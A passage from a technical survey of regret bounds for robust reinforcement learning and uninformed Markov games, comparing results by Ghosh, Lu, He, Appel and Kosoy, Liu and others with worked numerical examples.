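### Robust-value regret

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, measure the learner's performance over K episodes by

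$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V^{*}_{\sigma}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}_{\sigma}(s_1)\Big].$$

Here s₁ is the starting state, π_k is the policy the learner plays in episode k, V with superscript π_k is that policy's worst-case value, and V\* is the robust value. We can call this sum robust-value regret.

The learner receives neither term as a reward. Suppose a simulated machine fails with probability 0.1 a day, and a total variation radius of 0.2 lets nature raise this to 0.3. The operator can sell a machine for 3.0, and the discount factor is again 0.9. Running a machine is worth 5.26 in the simulator but 2.70 in the worst case. A learner that runs all of 1,000 training machines therefore collects 5,260 and has a regret of 300, while one that sells them all collects 3,000 and has no regret.

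This way of scoring makes sense if only the finished policy matters, not the rewards earned during training. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a provider who sees feedback only from the nominal system and supplies policies to clients who keep their deployment details private. If the provider's regret is R after K episodes, a policy drawn at random from those played has an expected worst-case value within R/K of the best.

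### One assumption about training and one about deployment

The theorems assume that the training environment belongs to the learner's model class, which is ordinary realizability applied only to training. This class usually contains every kernel on a known, finite list of states and actions, including kernels that change from step to step within an episode. It therefore includes a simulator in which every machine starts on its sound part, because the day's number shows which part is in use. No fixed kernel describes a simulator that starts machines on the sound part in odd episodes and on the worn part in even ones.

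The other assumption, containment, is that the deployment kernel lies within σ of P\*. The regret theorems do not use it, because regret is defined in terms of P\* and σ, not the deployment kernel. If the real machines fail with probability 0.5, the learner's regret and the bound on it stay the same.

Whether the uncertainty set contains the true environment matters only when someone deploys the policy. If it does, and the policy's worst-case value is within ε of the best achievable worst-case value V\*, then the policy's value in the true environment is at least V\* − ε, instead of the usual V\*. More training reduces ε, but it can't show that the radius σ is large enough for the set to contain the true environment.

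### Optimistic robust value iteration

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, which they call both RVI and ORVIT, repeats three stages in every episode. It first estimates the nominal kernel by counting. If the learner has tried action a in state s at step h on N occasions, the estimated probability of each next state is the fraction of those occasions on which that state followed.

The algorithm then plans backwards from the last step of the episode. For each state and action it computes

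$$\overline{Q}_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{ r_h(s,a) + \min_{P \in \widehat{\mathcal{P}}_h(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\overline{V}_{h+1}(s') + B_h(s,a),\; H \Big\}.$$

The set in the inner minimum is the ball of radius σ around the estimated distribution, and the value of a state at the next step is its highest Q over all actions. H is the number of steps in an episode, and no policy can earn more than H because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bonus B allows for errors in the estimate and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The algorithm also computes a lower estimate by subtracting the bonus, and uses the gap between the upper and lower estimates to set the bonus.

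In the last stage, the learner plays the action with the highest Q in each state and adds the transitions it observes to its data. The inner minimum makes the learner pessimistic about deployment, but the bonus keeps it optimistic about an action until it has tried that action often enough to know its worst-case value.

Ghosh and colleagues apply this to two distances. The χ² divergence of P from P\* is the sum over next states of (P − P\*)²/P\*, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of P log(P/P\*). They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

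$$\sqrt{H^4(1+\sigma)SAK}\ \ (\chi^2), \qquad \sqrt{\frac{H^4 e^{2H^2} SAK}{P_{\min}\,\sigma^2}}\ \ (\text{KL}),$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and P_min is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel.

With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and σ = 1, the χ² bound over K episodes is 1,265√K, so the average shortfall is at most 0.1 after 160 million episodes. The KL bound contains a factor of e¹⁰⁰, about 10⁴³, which makes it useless at this horizon.

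### States that training never reaches

The bonus can't help with a state the learner can't reach. In an example with 12-day episodes, a working machine earns 1 a day and a leaking one earns nothing. Machines never leak in the simulator, but a total variation radius of 0.1 lets nature cause a leak on the first night with probability 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, nature can't change any other transition. On day 2 the operator may turn one of two valves on a leaking machine. The correct valve returns it to work from day 3, and the wrong one leaves it leaking until the episode ends.

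After a leak, the correct valve is worth 10 more than the wrong one. The operator's worst-case value is therefore 11.9 with the correct valve and 10.9 with the wrong one.

An environment in which the left valve is correct and one in which the right valve is correct differ only in what happens to a leaking machine. A learner therefore sees the same data in both and must choose between the valves in the same way. If it plans to turn the left valve in 70% of episodes, its regret is 0.3K in the first environment and 0.7K in the second. Whatever percentage it chooses, the two regrets add up to K, so at least one of them is K/2 or more. Over 10,000 episodes, that is at least 5,000, even though the learner collects the full reward of 12 in every training episode.

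With a general radius and horizon, the same argument gives σ(H − 2)K/2. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound of order σHK for any learning algorithm. They call the problem support shift, because nature can move probability outside the nominal distribution's support, the set of outcomes with positive probability. A learner that could start the simulator in any state would avoid the problem, since it could set up a leak and try both valves.

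A state that is merely very rare causes almost as much trouble. Dong and colleagues claimed the first regret bound for this setting, of order SH²√(AK) for balls in L1 distance. They assumed that every next state has positive nominal probability, and described this as mostly a technical convenience. If the simulator produces a leak once in a billion episodes, the assumption holds, but a learner will almost certainly see no leak in its first ten million episodes, and its regret will grow in proportion to K during that time. Making leaks rarer can extend this period indefinitely, so a bound that doesn't depend on how rare they are can't be right.

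Lu and colleagues report that the proof misuses a lemma and that the claimed regret bound is invalid. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues found flaws in two lemmas of the 2024 conference version.

### Assumptions that avoid support shift

One remedy is to assume a worst state in which the agent's actions make no difference. Suppose the designer adds a "scrapped" state in which the machine earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Nature now scraps the machine with probability 0.1 instead of making it leak. Both valve policies then have a worst-case value of 10.9 and zero regret.

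Lu and colleagues use a general version of this assumption, that the lowest optimal robust value of any state is zero. With it, they prove regret of order √K for total variation balls. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best worst-case value from about

$$\min\{H, 1/\sigma\}\cdot \frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring logarithms. The number falls as the radius grows, because nature can send more of the probability to the worthless state at every step, so that later rewards count for less. With 20 steps and σ = 0.2, the first factor is 5 instead of 20.

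The assumption suits problems with a natural point of failure, such as the emergency state in Lu and colleagues' inventory model. But in the machine example, the assumption removes the regret by lowering the benchmark from 11.9 to 10.9. The learner still has no information about the valves, so if real machines leak but nobody scraps them, it may turn the wrong valve and still meet its guarantee.

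Another remedy is to choose a set that excludes new states. The χ² and KL divergences are infinite if P gives positive probability to a state to which P\* gives probability zero, so no ball of finite radius contains such a P. Lu and colleagues also exclude new states, by using sets that limit the ratio of each probability to its nominal value. For multi-agent problems, *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) includes the restriction in its definition of the uncertainty set and calls it essential for online learning, because the learner can't observe states outside the nominal support.

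This remedy improves the regret bound but requires a stronger containment assumption. The designer must now be sure that the simulator includes everything that can happen. If the simulator never produces a leak and real machines leak once in a million days, the real kernel is outside χ² and KL balls of any radius.

### When the nominal environment only rarely shows the worst case

Even a shared support doesn't guarantee that training visits the states that matter. Suppose the agent starts on a chain of n states. At each one, the simulator moves it, with equal probability, either along the chain or to a safe state that earns 1 a step. At the end of the chain, one of two actions leads to a state that earns 1, and the other to a state that earns nothing.

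A χ² ball of radius 1 around a fair coin includes a coin that always lands the same way. In the worst case the agent therefore always reaches the end of the chain, and its worst-case value is 1 or 0 depending on its final action. In training it reaches the end on average only once in 2ⁿ episodes. It has about a 37% chance of never reaching the end in the first 2ⁿ episodes, and until it does, it can only guess which final action is right. Its expected regret over those episodes is therefore at least 0.18 × 2ⁿ in one of the two versions of the environment.

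For 2ⁿ episodes, the χ² bound for RVI grows like 2^(n/2) times a polynomial in n, which is too small to allow for this once the chain is long enough, whatever the constants and logarithms. With a smaller radius, nature can do the same to a coin that keeps the agent on the chain with probability 1/(1 + σ). Ghosh and colleagues present the bound as free of structural assumptions and nearly optimal, but their lower-bound example has only one random transition, so nature's changes can't build up over several steps. Every term of their χ² bonus is also proportional to √σ, so the bonus almost disappears for a very small ball, although the learner still has to estimate P\*. The KL bound is large enough to allow for the chain because it includes a factor of e^(2H²).

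He and colleagues make the difficulty explicit with the supremal visitation ratio,

$$C_{vr} = \sup_{\pi,h,s} \frac{q^{\pi}_h(s)}{d^{\pi}_h(s)},$$

where d is the probability that policy π is in state s at step h under the nominal kernel, and q is the same probability under the worst-case kernel for π. If machines leak on the first night with probability 0.001 in the simulator and nature can add 0.1, the ratio for the leaking state is 101. It is infinite if simulated machines never leak, and it is 2ⁿ for the chain.

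Their algorithm, ORBIT, also combines a robust Bellman equation with a bonus. For total variation balls, the main term of its regret bound is of order

$$\sqrt{C_{vr}\,S^3AH^4K}.$$

They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order √(C_vr K) on every problem, so regret must depend on the ratio. When the ratio is not limited, they construct problems for all three distances in which it is 2^(2A) and regret is at least of order 2^A√K. This result agrees with the chain example and contradicts the assumption-free χ² bound.

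Ghosh and colleagues object in their 2025 paper that a designer does not know the ratio in advance. The objection is fair because the ratio depends on which states would be dangerous in deployment, and the learner may have little data about those states. But the lower bound means that leaving the ratio out of a theorem about the learner does not remove the difficulty.

When several agents learn together, regret can also grow with the number of joint actions. In *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give each agent its own uncertainty set and measure regret by how much an agent could raise its worst-case value by changing only its own policy. Under total variation, support shift again makes regret linear in K. Even without support shift, they find games in which regret is at least of order √(KJ),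 where J is the number of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions, which multiplies √K by about 3,100. Farhat and colleagues attribute the dependence on J to having to estimate the whole kernel before finding the worst case.

The 2026 multi-agent paper replaces the numbers of states and joint actions in its bound with a coefficient that measures how well errors on training data predict errors in worst-case values. Regret still grows like √K. The new bound can be much smaller in games with enough structure, but the earlier lower bound implies that some factor in it must be large in games without that structure.

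### Learning which candidate kernel is true

*Online MDP with Transition Prototypes* (Sun, Qi and Shen, 2024) uses a robust set for a different purpose. The learner has a finite list of candidate kernels, or prototypes, for each step of an episode, and assumes that one candidate in each list is exactly right. A hospital planning cancer screening might take its candidates from local records, a national model and an international study. The learner trains in the environment where its policy will be used. Regret is the reward of the best policy for the true kernel minus the learner's expected reward.

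In every episode, the algorithm discards candidates that are too far from the recorded frequencies and plays the robust policy for those that remain. For each step it checks the state and action with the most data. It keeps a candidate if its L1 distance from the frequencies there is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{4n\ln(3LT/\delta)}{N}},$$

where n is the number of possible next states, L the number of steps, T the number of episodes and N the number of observations. Suppose the candidates for a machine are failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, which are 0.8 apart in L1 distance. With L = 10, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit falls below 0.8 after 167 observations.

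With probability at least 1 − δ, the true kernel stays in the set throughout. The robust value is then a valid lower bound in every episode, and it can only rise as the learner removes candidates. Sun and colleagues call this endogenous robustness, because the uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of data and disappears as data arrive. In exogenous robustness, the environment may change, so the radius stays fixed even when the learner knows P\* perfectly.

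They bound the regret by

$$L^2\gamma\sqrt{4TSA\ln(3LT/\delta)}.$$

The constant γ comes from assuming that if a candidate is within some distance of the truth for one state and action, it is within γ times that distance for every other state and action at the same step. The learner can therefore learn something about the actions it didn't take from the ones it did.

The algorithm needs this assumption because it has no exploration bonus. Suppose the operator can also sell each machine for 3.0. Running a machine is worth 5.26 under one candidate and 1.82 under the other, so the robust policy is to sell. Both candidates predict the same outcome after a sale, so selling cannot distinguish them and the set never shrinks. If the true failure probability is 0.1, the operator gives up 2.26 on every machine. The assumption excludes this case because it requires any two candidates with the same predictions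 about selling to have the same predictions about running.

In a small grid world, Sun and colleagues' method still worked with random candidates that broke the assumption, but with ten such candidates a standard non-robust algorithm was slightly ahead after 2,000 episodes. The theorem also provides no fallback guarantee if every candidate is wrong. In that case, enough data will usually eliminate all the candidates, leaving the algorithm without a set to plan against.

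## Regret bounds when nature chooses within sets the learner does not know

In the valve example, the learner had a regret of at least 5,000 after 10,000 episodes, because the simulator never produced a leak it could learn from. The same learner does much better if it learns in the environment where its rewards count. As long as no machine leaks, it collects the full 12 in every episode, even though it doesn't know which valve is correct. At the first leak it may turn the wrong valve and lose 10, but it then knows that the other valve is correct, so it loses at most 10 in total from not knowing at the start.

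In this setting, nature chooses from the permitted sets during learning, and regret depends on the rewards the learner actually receives. But the designer now supplies a class of hypotheses about the sets, at least one of which must be true, instead of the sets themselves.

### Maximin regret

Appel and Kosoy write f^M(a) for the worst-case expected reward of action a under hypothesis M, so the best guarantee under M is the largest of these numbers. Suppose a learning algorithm π plays T rounds, and in round t it takes action a_t, observes o_t and receives the reward r(a_t, o_t). Its maximin regret against M is

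$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta}\Big( T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big).$$

The outer maximum covers every environment θ consistent with M.

Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 for one action and guarantees less for every other action. If that action's average reward is actually 0.8, a learner that always takes it has an expected total reward of 800 over 1,000 rounds. The benchmark is 700, so the learner's regret in this environment is −100. The formula instead uses the least favourable environment, where the action's average reward is exactly 0.7 and this learner's regret is zero. A bound on the formula's value therefore limits regret in every environment consistent with the hypothesis.

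### Why the benchmark is not the best policy in hindsight

With only one state, a learner can compete with the best fixed action in hindsight even if rewards change adversarially. Kosoy notes that, for a finite number of actions, the regret is of the same order as when each action's rewards follow a fixed distribution. With several steps per episode, the learner can no longer compete in this way.

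The evidence comes from research on Markov games, in which two players act in each state and together determine the reward and next state. Nature in a robust MDP is one such player, whose action is the distribution it picks. In an "unknown" or "uninformed" game, the learner sees the rewards and states but not the other player's actions.

In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) construct a game that works like a combination lock. At each of H steps, the learner sees one of two states and chooses one of two actions. A fixed secret code determines the right action in each state. In every episode, the opponent draws new random bits to decide which state follows a right action and which follows a wrong one, so the states look like coin tosses whatever the learner does. The learner gets the high reward only at the end, and only if every action was right.

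The best fixed policy in hindsight uses the code in every episode. The learner has to find that code among 2^H possibilities, with no sign of whether a guess was nearly right. Tian and colleagues prove that its regret is at least of order

$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H T},\; T\}.$$

With 20 steps per episode, regret grows linearly for roughly the first million episodes. More computing power doesn't help, because the learner lacks information.

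*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) also gives a simpler case with only one state. The opponent tosses a fair coin H times per episode, and the learner earns 1 if it correctly guesses the last toss after seeing the others. It can't expect more than 0.5 per episode. The best policy in hindsight, however, can match the first H − 1 tosses of each episode to the toss that followed them. If the number of episodes, T, is less than 2^(H−2), most of these sequences occur only once, and this policy averages at least 0.75. Every learner then has a regret of at least T/4, because the benchmark is fitted to random tosses after the fact. Guessing at random achieves the maximin value of 0.5.

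### Results from robust reinforcement learning and game theory

Two of the results on learning while nature chooses come from outside infra-Bayesianism, one from robust reinforcement learning and one from game theory. The research communities therefore don't divide by whether they study learning from a fixed nominal environment or learning against nature.

Appel and Kosoy cite a 2013 paper by Lim, Xu and Mannor, *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, in which the learner interacts with the robust MDP itself. For each state and action, either the next state follows one fixed distribution or nature may choose any distribution from a known set, and the learner does not know which. A machine operator, for example, would know that nature can choose any failure probability from 0.1 to 0.3 if it interferes, but not whether it interferes. Appel and Kosoy call this a very narrow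 special case of their framework because the learner must already know every set from which nature might choose.

Tian and colleagues assume the learner doesn't know how the game works. They measure regret against the game's minimax value, the reward the learner could guarantee if it knew the game. Their bound also covers robust MDPs, which we can treat as games by letting each of the opponent's actions specify a permitted next-state distribution for every action the learner might take. The opponent may have an enormous number of actions, but the bound doesn't depend on that number.

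Their algorithm, V-OL, keeps a value estimate for every state and step, and runs a separate bandit algorithm in each state to choose actions. It doesn't estimate transition probabilities, because the opponent can change them from one episode to the next. For the same reason, old observations can be misleading. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a state whose cost is 0 for most of the game and then 1 per visit. If the cost is 0 for 990,000 visits and 1 for the last 10,000, the average never rises above 0.01. A learner that relies on this average underestimates the total cost by almost 10,000.

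V-OL therefore gives extra weight to recent observations, controlled by a parameter G. Its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{G H^5 S A T} + \frac{TH}{G} + H^2 S,$$

where S is the number of states at each step, A the number of the learner's actions, and T the number of episodes. A larger G makes the estimates noisier, which increases the first term, but they adapt faster, which reduces the second. When T is at least H³SA, the best compromise gives regret of order

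$$H^2 (SA)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

With 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and a billion episodes, G is about 23. On a state's 10,000th visit, the newest observation then gets 2.3% of the weight, compared with 0.01% in a plain average.

If regret grows like T^(2/3), cutting the average regret per episode to a tenth takes a thousand times as many episodes, compared with a hundred times as many if it grows like √T. Researchers had already achieved √T regret for learners that can see the opponent's actions. In a robust MDP, the opponent's action is nature's choice of distribution, and the learner sees only one outcome drawn from it.

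### Imprecise bandits and their geometry

Kosoy's thesis proves a √T regret bound for single-state problems in which each action has an unknown credal set of outcome distributions. In the linear version, a hypothesis is a vector z with Z coordinates. For each action, z determines W linear equations, and the credal set contains every distribution that satisfies them. The traffic hypotheses have this form. Their vector holds the expected crossing traffic, the expected number of leisure trips and a constant, and the two equations require a distribution to have those expectations.

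As Appel and Kosoy restate it, the regret bound is of order

$$Z^2\Big(\frac{1}{\mathrm{sine}}+1\Big) R\,\sqrt{WT},$$

apart from logarithms. It doesn't depend on the number of actions or outcomes. R is a generalised condition number. In numerical work, a condition number measures how much a calculation can magnify errors in its inputs.

The other constant, called sine, concerns the angle at which a credal set meets the boundary of the space of probability distributions. With three possible outcomes, this space is a triangle, and a credal set defined by one linear equation is a line segment across it. The expected reward is lowest at one end of the segment, on a side of the triangle. If the learner misplaces the line by a distance d, this end moves by d divided by the sine of the angle between the line and the side. At a right angle it moves by d, but at 6 degrees it moves almost ten times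 as far, and the guarantee the learner computes from this endpoint can be wrong by a correspondingly large amount.

For special cases, Kosoy also proves lower bounds that scale with the dimension, R and a constant based on the sine, so the dependence on the geometry is not merely an artefact of the proof. In ordinary linear bandits with D features, the best regret any algorithm can guarantee in general is of order D√T, up to logarithmic factors. Appel and Kosoy reduced Z² to Z in the imprecise case, which gives the same linear dependence on the dimension.

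### Comparing an estimate with a set

Appel and Kosoy obtained this improvement from a general method for classes of partial hypotheses. Their learner estimates an outcome distribution for each action and must judge which hypotheses are compatible with the estimates. For this they need a distance between sets that is not symmetric:

$$D(\Psi \to \Phi) = \max_{\mu\in\Psi}\,\min_{\nu\in\Phi}\, D(\mu,\nu).$$

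The distance from Ψ to Φ is zero whenever Φ contains Ψ. If the learner estimates a machine's failure probability at 0.2, the distance from this estimate to the interval [0.1, 0.3] is zero, because nature could produce a frequency of 0.2 while staying within the interval. The distance from the interval to the estimate is 0.10, which is the Hellinger distance between a failure probability of 0.2 and one of 0.1, the farthest point in the interval. A symmetric distance would count the width of the interval as an error, although no observation could correct it.

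### The price of finding out

A learner should choose actions that either earn a good reward or help it distinguish between hypotheses. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient to measure how well a learner can do this when each hypothesis is an ordinary probability model. Appel and Kosoy's version for partial hypotheses, the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, is

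$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H},\bar M)=\min_{p}\,\max_{w}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{M\sim w,\,a\sim p}\big[\max f^M - f^{\bar M}(a)\big] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim w,\,a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

The learner has an estimate M̄ and chooses a probability p for each action. An adversary then assigns the hypotheses weights w that sum to at most 1. It chooses them to maximise the gap between the best guarantee and the reward the learner expects, but the hypotheses must on average stay close to the estimate. The adversary can include a hypothesis that is too far away only with reduced weight. If the squared distance is 2ε², the weight is at most one half. The coefficient is called "fuzzy" because there is no sharp cutoff.

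In an invented case that we can solve exactly, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives either 1 or 0. The learner estimates that the risky action gives 1 with probability 0.4. Under one hypothesis, this probability is also 0.4, and under another it is at least 0.6. If the learner takes the risky action with probability q, its expected loss is 0.1q under the first hypothesis and 0.1 + 0.1q under the second.

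The squared Hellinger distance from the estimate to the second hypothesis is 0.0202 for the risky action and zero for the safe one. The second hypothesis can therefore have a weight of at most ε²/(0.0202q), or 1 if that is smaller. For small ε, the adversary gives it this weight and puts the rest on the first hypothesis, so the learner's expected loss is

$$0.1q + 0.1\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{0.0202\,q}.$$

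The best choice of q is about 7ε, which makes the coefficient about 1.4ε. With ε = 0.01, the learner takes the risky action in 7% of rounds and the coefficient is 0.014. If the learner never took the risky action, it could not rule out the second hypothesis, and its loss could be 0.1 in every round.

### An estimator that works like a betting market

The learner still needs estimates that stay close to whichever hypothesis is true. Appel and Kosoy run an imaginary betting market with one bettor for each hypothesis. The learner's estimates are the market odds, which the algorithm sets so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds are far from a true hypothesis, its bettor makes money on average. No bettor can own more than the total wealth, so the odds can't stay far from a true hypothesis for long.

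After an observation o, the algorithm multiplies a bettor's wealth by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu(o)}{m(o)}} + D_H^2(m,\nu),$$

where m is the market's distribution and ν is the closest distribution the bettor's hypothesis allows. In the example, the odds imply a success probability of 0.4, and the second hypothesis allows 0.6 or more. Its bettor's wealth rises by a factor of 1.24 after a success and falls by a factor of 0.84 after a failure. If the real probability is 0.6, the wealth grows by about 6% per trial on average over a long run. A bettor that starts with a quarter of the wealth would own everything after about 23 trials if the odds stayed at 0.4, so the odds have to move before then. This reasoning leads to the bound of ln(2|ℋ|/δ) on the total estimation error for a finite class.

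An estimate can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy return to an action that pays at least 0.7 according to a true hypothesis and really pays 0.8. If the estimate is always 0.9, its distance from the hypothesis is zero, but it overestimates the reward by 0.1 in every round. They therefore add a pessimistic bettor that gains when rewards are lower than the market expects. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total overestimate is then at most

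$$\sqrt{T}\Big(2\sqrt{\ln 2}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this comes to 470, or 0.047 per round.

### From estimates to regret

Appel and Kosoy's Theorem 1 combines the parts. Let β bound the total squared distance between the estimates and a true hypothesis, and let α bound the total overestimate of the reward, each with probability at least 1 − δ. In each round, the learner uses the action probabilities p that minimise the coefficient for its current estimate. With ε = √(β/T), its regret is then at most

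$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H}) + \alpha + 2T\delta,$$

where dec_ε(ℋ) is the coefficient for the least favourable estimate.

The proof splits each round's loss into two parts. The first is the difference between the estimated and the actual reward, which adds up to at most α. The second is the gap between the true hypothesis's guarantee and the estimated reward. In a round where the estimate is within ε of the true hypothesis, this gap is at most the coefficient. If the squared distance L between them is larger than ε², the true hypothesis can still have weight ε²/L, so the gap is at most L/ε² times the coefficient.

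The gap in every round is therefore at most (1 + L/ε²) times the coefficient. The distances L add up to at most β, which equals Tε², so the total is at most 2T times the coefficient. The last term, 2Tδ, accounts for the chance that either bound fails.

### Robust MDPs and half-space hypotheses

To apply this to robust MDPs, Appel and Kosoy treat a whole episode as one round, in which the learner chooses a policy that depends on the state and the step. Nature may use the history within the episode to pick a distribution, which Tian and colleagues' definition of the opponent's policy doesn't allow.

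Their class contains every robust MDP with S states, A actions and H steps that satisfies a limit on rewards. The limit requires nature to have a way of choosing distributions that keeps the expected reward for the rest of the episode at 1 or less, whichever state and action the learner has reached.

This class is too large for the market, because a credal set can have infinitely many shapes. Appel and Kosoy replace it with much simpler hypotheses. For each state and step, such a hypothesis recommends one action and requires only that

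$$\mathbb{E}[\,r + f(s')\,] \ge c$$

after that action, where s′ is the next state, f assigns each state a number from 0 to 1, and c is a constant. After any other action, nature may do anything. The distributions satisfying the inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary, so they form a half-space.

So little information is enough because of the robust Bellman equation. For any robust MDP in the original class, the simpler hypothesis recommends the best action in each state, with f(s′) set to the robust value of the next state and c to the robust value of the current one. Every distribution nature could originally choose satisfies the inequality, so the simpler hypothesis is true whenever the original is. By backward induction from the last step, a learner that follows the recommendations is still guaranteed at least the original robust value. Low regret against the simpler hypothesis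 therefore implies low regret against the original.

Suppose a machine earns 1 on each day it starts in working order, fails overnight with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and runs for three days. Its robust value is 2.19 at the start and 1.7 if it still works on the second day. (Dividing all rewards by 3 would bring them within Appel and Kosoy's limit.) The half-space hypothesis for the first day requires today's reward plus 1.7 times the probability of surviving the night to be at least 2.19. With a reward of 1, the survival probability must be at least 0.7. The hypothesis drops the lower limit of 0.1 on the failure probability, because a more reliable machine can't reduce the guarantee.

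A half-space hypothesis needs about S + 1 numbers for each state and step, or about HS² in total. Appel and Kosoy build a special version of the market for these hypotheses, with an estimation error β of order HS², apart from logarithms. They also show that the coefficient, with a distance adapted to robust MDPs, is at most

$$2\sqrt{2(HSA+1)}\;\varepsilon.$$

We can now put both into Theorem 1. Since ε is √(β/T), the main term is of order

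$$T\cdot\sqrt{HSA}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{HS^2}{T}} = H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

The overestimate α adds only a term of order H√T. This rate depends on the power of ε in the coefficient. If the coefficient were proportional to √ε, the same calculation would give T^(3/4).

### How close the bounds are to the best possible

Liu and colleagues later proved a √T bound for uninformed Markov games with a new algorithm that tests many candidate tables of future losses, each with its own policy. The algorithm reduces a candidate's weight if its prediction for one step doesn't fit its predictions for the next. Like the half-space method, it tests claims about the value of each state without working out everything nature can do. Liu and colleagues developed parts of the proof with OpenAI's GPT-6 and report that they checked it all themselves.

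We convert the bounds to the same units so that they can be compared. Appel and Kosoy limit the reward for a whole episode to 1, so we multiply their bound by H to allow a reward of 1 at every step. Liu and colleagues count the states at all steps together, so we replace their S with HS. We calculate the last column for 10 steps, 20 states per step and 4 actions, leaving out constants and logarithms.

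| Result | Order of regret | Lower than Tian and colleagues' bound after |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | H²(SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | – |
| Appel and Kosoy | H² √(S³AT) | 5.1 billion episodes |
| Liu and colleagues | H^(5/2) S √(AT) | 640 million episodes |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | H^(3/2) √(SAT) | – |

The faster rates therefore give lower regret bounds only in very long runs, unless the problem is small. With 5 states and 2 actions, Appel and Kosoy's bound becomes the lower one after about 156,000 episodes.

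The lower bound in the table comes from ordinary MDPs, which are robust MDPs with only one distribution in each set. At the sizes used in the table, Appel and Kosoy's bound is 63 times as large and Liu and colleagues' is 45 times as large. Since regret grows like √T, a bound 45 times as large requires about 2,000 times as many episodes to guarantee the same average loss. Nobody has shown whether better algorithms can close this gap or whether learning against nature is that much harder than learning an ordinary MDP.

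For general classes of partial hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy derive a lower bound from the coefficient. It uses the coefficient at a much smaller ε than their upper bound does, so the two bounds don't match. If the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4), leaving aside the regret from estimation, and the lower bound is of order √T. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000. When the coefficient is proportional to ε, as for robust MDPs, the lower bound doesn't apply.

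The two bounds determine which classes are learnable, meaning that regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. No algorithm can achieve this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm achieves it if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and an estimator's errors grow more slowly than T raised to some power below 1.

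### What the guarantees leave out

These robust MDP and Markov game bounds all require episodes that start afresh, so they don't apply to the choice between heaven and hell. They also require a finite number of states, which the learner can observe. With 1,000 states, the factor S^(3/2) in Appel and Kosoy's bound is about 32,000. Merging states to halve their number would cut the bound by a factor of 2.8, but the coarser model may guarantee less reward.

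The benchmark for regret can be low. Liu and colleagues point out that Appel and Kosoy use the value of a game in which nature moves after the learner. In the original three-state example, letting nature see the action before it sets p lowers the guarantee from 2.37 to 1.89, just as making the set rectangular did. A learner could therefore have no regret against 1.89 and still fall 0.48 short of 2.37.

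Another way to raise the benchmark is to replace the worst possible opponent with the worst combination of choices the opponent made during play, as Ratliff and colleagues (2026) do in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*. Against an opponent that never changes its policy, this benchmark equals the reward of the best response. The learner's regret is of order √T in that case and T^(2/3) in the worst case. Liu and colleagues' √T bound holds for this stronger benchmark against every opponent.

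Appel and Kosoy's benchmark also rises when nature is predictable. Their class includes ordinary MDPs, so if nature always uses one kernel, the hypothesis containing only that kernel is true and the learner competes with the best policy for it. But the benchmark can be low even when nature follows a simple pattern. Suppose each episode consists of one choice, and going left gives a reward of 1 in odd episodes and 0 in even ones, while going right does the reverse. An agent that noticed the pattern would get 1 every time. Ratliff and colleagues' benchmark is 0.5, which an agent can achieve on average by tossing a coin. Appel and Kosoy's is 0, because a robust MDP has a separate set for each action, and either action may give 0.

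The designer could fix this by treating each pair of episodes as one longer episode. The class would then include the hypothesis that left gives the reward first and right gives it second, and the learner's regret would be measured against an average reward of 1 per choice. But the longer episodes would increase the regret bound, and the designer would have to suspect a pattern of length two before learning began.

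## Computational results and simulations

A regret bound limits the reward a learner loses but not the time it needs to compute each action, so an algorithm with a good bound can still be too slow to run on any real problem.

### Planning against a known set

Planning is fast for a robust MDP with a separate uncertainty set for each state and action, because each round of the robust Bellman equation needs only small, separate minimisations. For a total variation ball of radius ρ, He and colleagues solve each one by sorting the next states by value and moving a total probability of ρ from the highest-valued states to the lowest. Suppose three next states are worth 10, 6 and 0 and have nominal probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With ρ = 0.6, the minimisation moves 0.5 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one to the worst, so the expected value drops from 6.8 to 1.2.

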